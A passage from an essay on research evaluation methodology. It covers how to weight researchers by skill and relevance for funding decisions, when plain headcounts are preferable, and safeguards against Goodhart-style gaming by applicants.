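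The best policy is to report relevance separately for each view. A funder who wants a single number can then choose her own probabilities and u, and publish them with the result.

### A range for each view

The two sources of uncertainty need separate treatment, as the core's weight shows. Suppose the analyst knows the weight to within a factor of 3.7 under either view, and for simplicity the other groups' weights are exact. It would be a mistake to multiply and divide 2.9 by 3.7, because a change in the core's weight also changes the field's average. If the weight is 7.3 instead of 2, the average rises from 0.68 to 1.75, and another member of the core is worth 4.2 average members. The results are:

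- first view: 1.4 to 4.2 average members
- second view: 0.1 to 1.1 average members

Suppose a year of a core researcher's work costs 1.25 times as much as an average member's. It is worth the money at every weight in the first view's range and at none in the second's. The analyst can stop refining her skill weights, since only evidence or arguments about relevance could change the decision. A combined range of 0.1 to 4.2 would be accurate but would not show that the decision depends on relevance.

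The analyst can find the inputs that matter by changing them one at a time. Halving the core's skill under the first view lowers the value of another member only from 2.9 to 2.1 times the average, and 2.1 would still justify the cost. She should also round the results, so that a weight of 2.94 with an error of this size becomes "about 3". The *Leiden Manifesto* (2015), ten principles for research evaluation by Hicks and Wouters with three colleagues, recommends error bars where possible and warns against false precision, such as giving a journal's average citations to three decimal places.

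### When a plain count is better

The simplest alternative is to count people under a stated rule, such as counting everyone who spent at least half of their working time last year on any topic from a published list. This also assigns weights, but only 0 or 1, so anyone who disagrees with the list can change it and count again.

In the invented field, leaving out the fringe gives 70 people, close to the 68 effective units under the first view. Under the second view, counting only the middle gives 50 people, compared with 57 effective units. Such a count is preferable to weights when the next researcher will resemble the average one, when the causes being compared differ in size by a factor of ten or more, or when the question is how fast a field is growing and the analyst can apply the same rule every year.

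A count is also better than weights that are too noisy. If reliability is below 0.5, the errors have a larger variance than the real differences, so on the logarithmic scale raw weights are typically further from the truth than equal weights. (*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* assesses medical measurements with a guideline that also describes an ICC below 0.5 as poor.) Shrinking the weights fixes this, but with a reliability of 0.2 it reduces the error variance by only a fifth compared with equal weights, which may not justify the raters' time.

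The count fails when the next researcher is unusual. A new member of the core counts as 1, but her weight is 2.9 or 0.35, depending on the view. People can also still manipulate the boundary, since a researcher can go from 0 to 1 by adding one listed topic to her project description.

### Safeguards against gaming

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the 1990s Australia funded university research largely by the number of papers, and by 2000 each refereed journal paper earned its university about 800 Australian dollars. Hicks and Wouters report that Australian researchers published more papers but in less-cited journals.

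Shrinkage protects against only some of the errors that come from selecting on scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes *regressional* Goodhart, where choosing the highest scores also selects for luck, from *extremal* Goodhart, where a score pushed very high no longer tracks the goal. Bayesian methods such as shrinkage can handle the first, but the second is harder to anticipate. Deliberate manipulation is a further problem, because a reliability estimate made before people had a reason to cheat no longer applies once they do.

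El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If extreme gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can make the outcome worse. Such gaps can easily arise in a field where one rater can enter 999 or where $300 buys 50 citations. Capping individual ratings before averaging them removes the largest of these gaps.

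Analysts should publish the inclusion rule, the formula and the treatment of outliers before they see the results. This prevents an analyst whose own group comes out low from finding a reason to use another database. Hicks and Wouters also want the people under evaluation to be able to check the data about them, which would catch missing papers and wrong affiliations.

But applicants who know the exact rules can also tailor their work to them. Manheim discusses keeping metrics secret, randomising them and choosing them afterwards, and warns that all of these can seem unfair. One compromise is to announce the procedure but leave part of it to chance. For example, the organiser can promise that an outside party will draw a random tenth of the works after the deadline and have experts read them closely. Before announcing anything, the organiser can also ask a few people to spend an hour working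 out how they would cheat.

**It is better to weight groups than named people.** If the analyst's estimate of each researcher is typically off by a factor of 4 and the errors are independent, the average of 20 estimates on a logarithmic scale is typically off by a factor of only 1.4. Publishing weights for groups also does less harm to a person whose weight is wrong, and gives each person less to gain from inflating her own. Hicks and Wouters recommend that evaluators judge individuals by reading their work. However, one exceptional person can be worth more than the rest of her group, so a decision about a particular hire still needs a separate judgement.

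**A second method is useful as a check.** In a follow-up to its post on shrinkage, GiveWell used the same mathematics to show why it helps to assess a charity in several different ways. Two methods with a reliability of 0.4 and independent errors have a combined reliability of 0.57, so a group rated 10 on both would get a weight of 3.7 instead of 2.5. The second method should have different weaknesses from the first. Citations are a poor check on peer ratings because fame raises both. A panel that reads anonymous work is a better check. The organiser should decide beforehand how large a gap between the methods she will investigate, since otherwise she may investigate only the results she dislikes.

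Each rater should disclose her employer, funders, close collaborators and research topics. The analyst can then recalculate each group's weight without the raters who have a stake in that group, and publish both results. In a small field, this may leave only two or three raters for some topics, and the weights for those topics should then have wider ranges.

Manheim also suggests using a metric as a standard to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. A funder could use the weights only to exclude groups below 0.2 under every view, then choose among the rest by reading their work. A group at 0.5 would then gain nothing by manipulating its weight up to 5.
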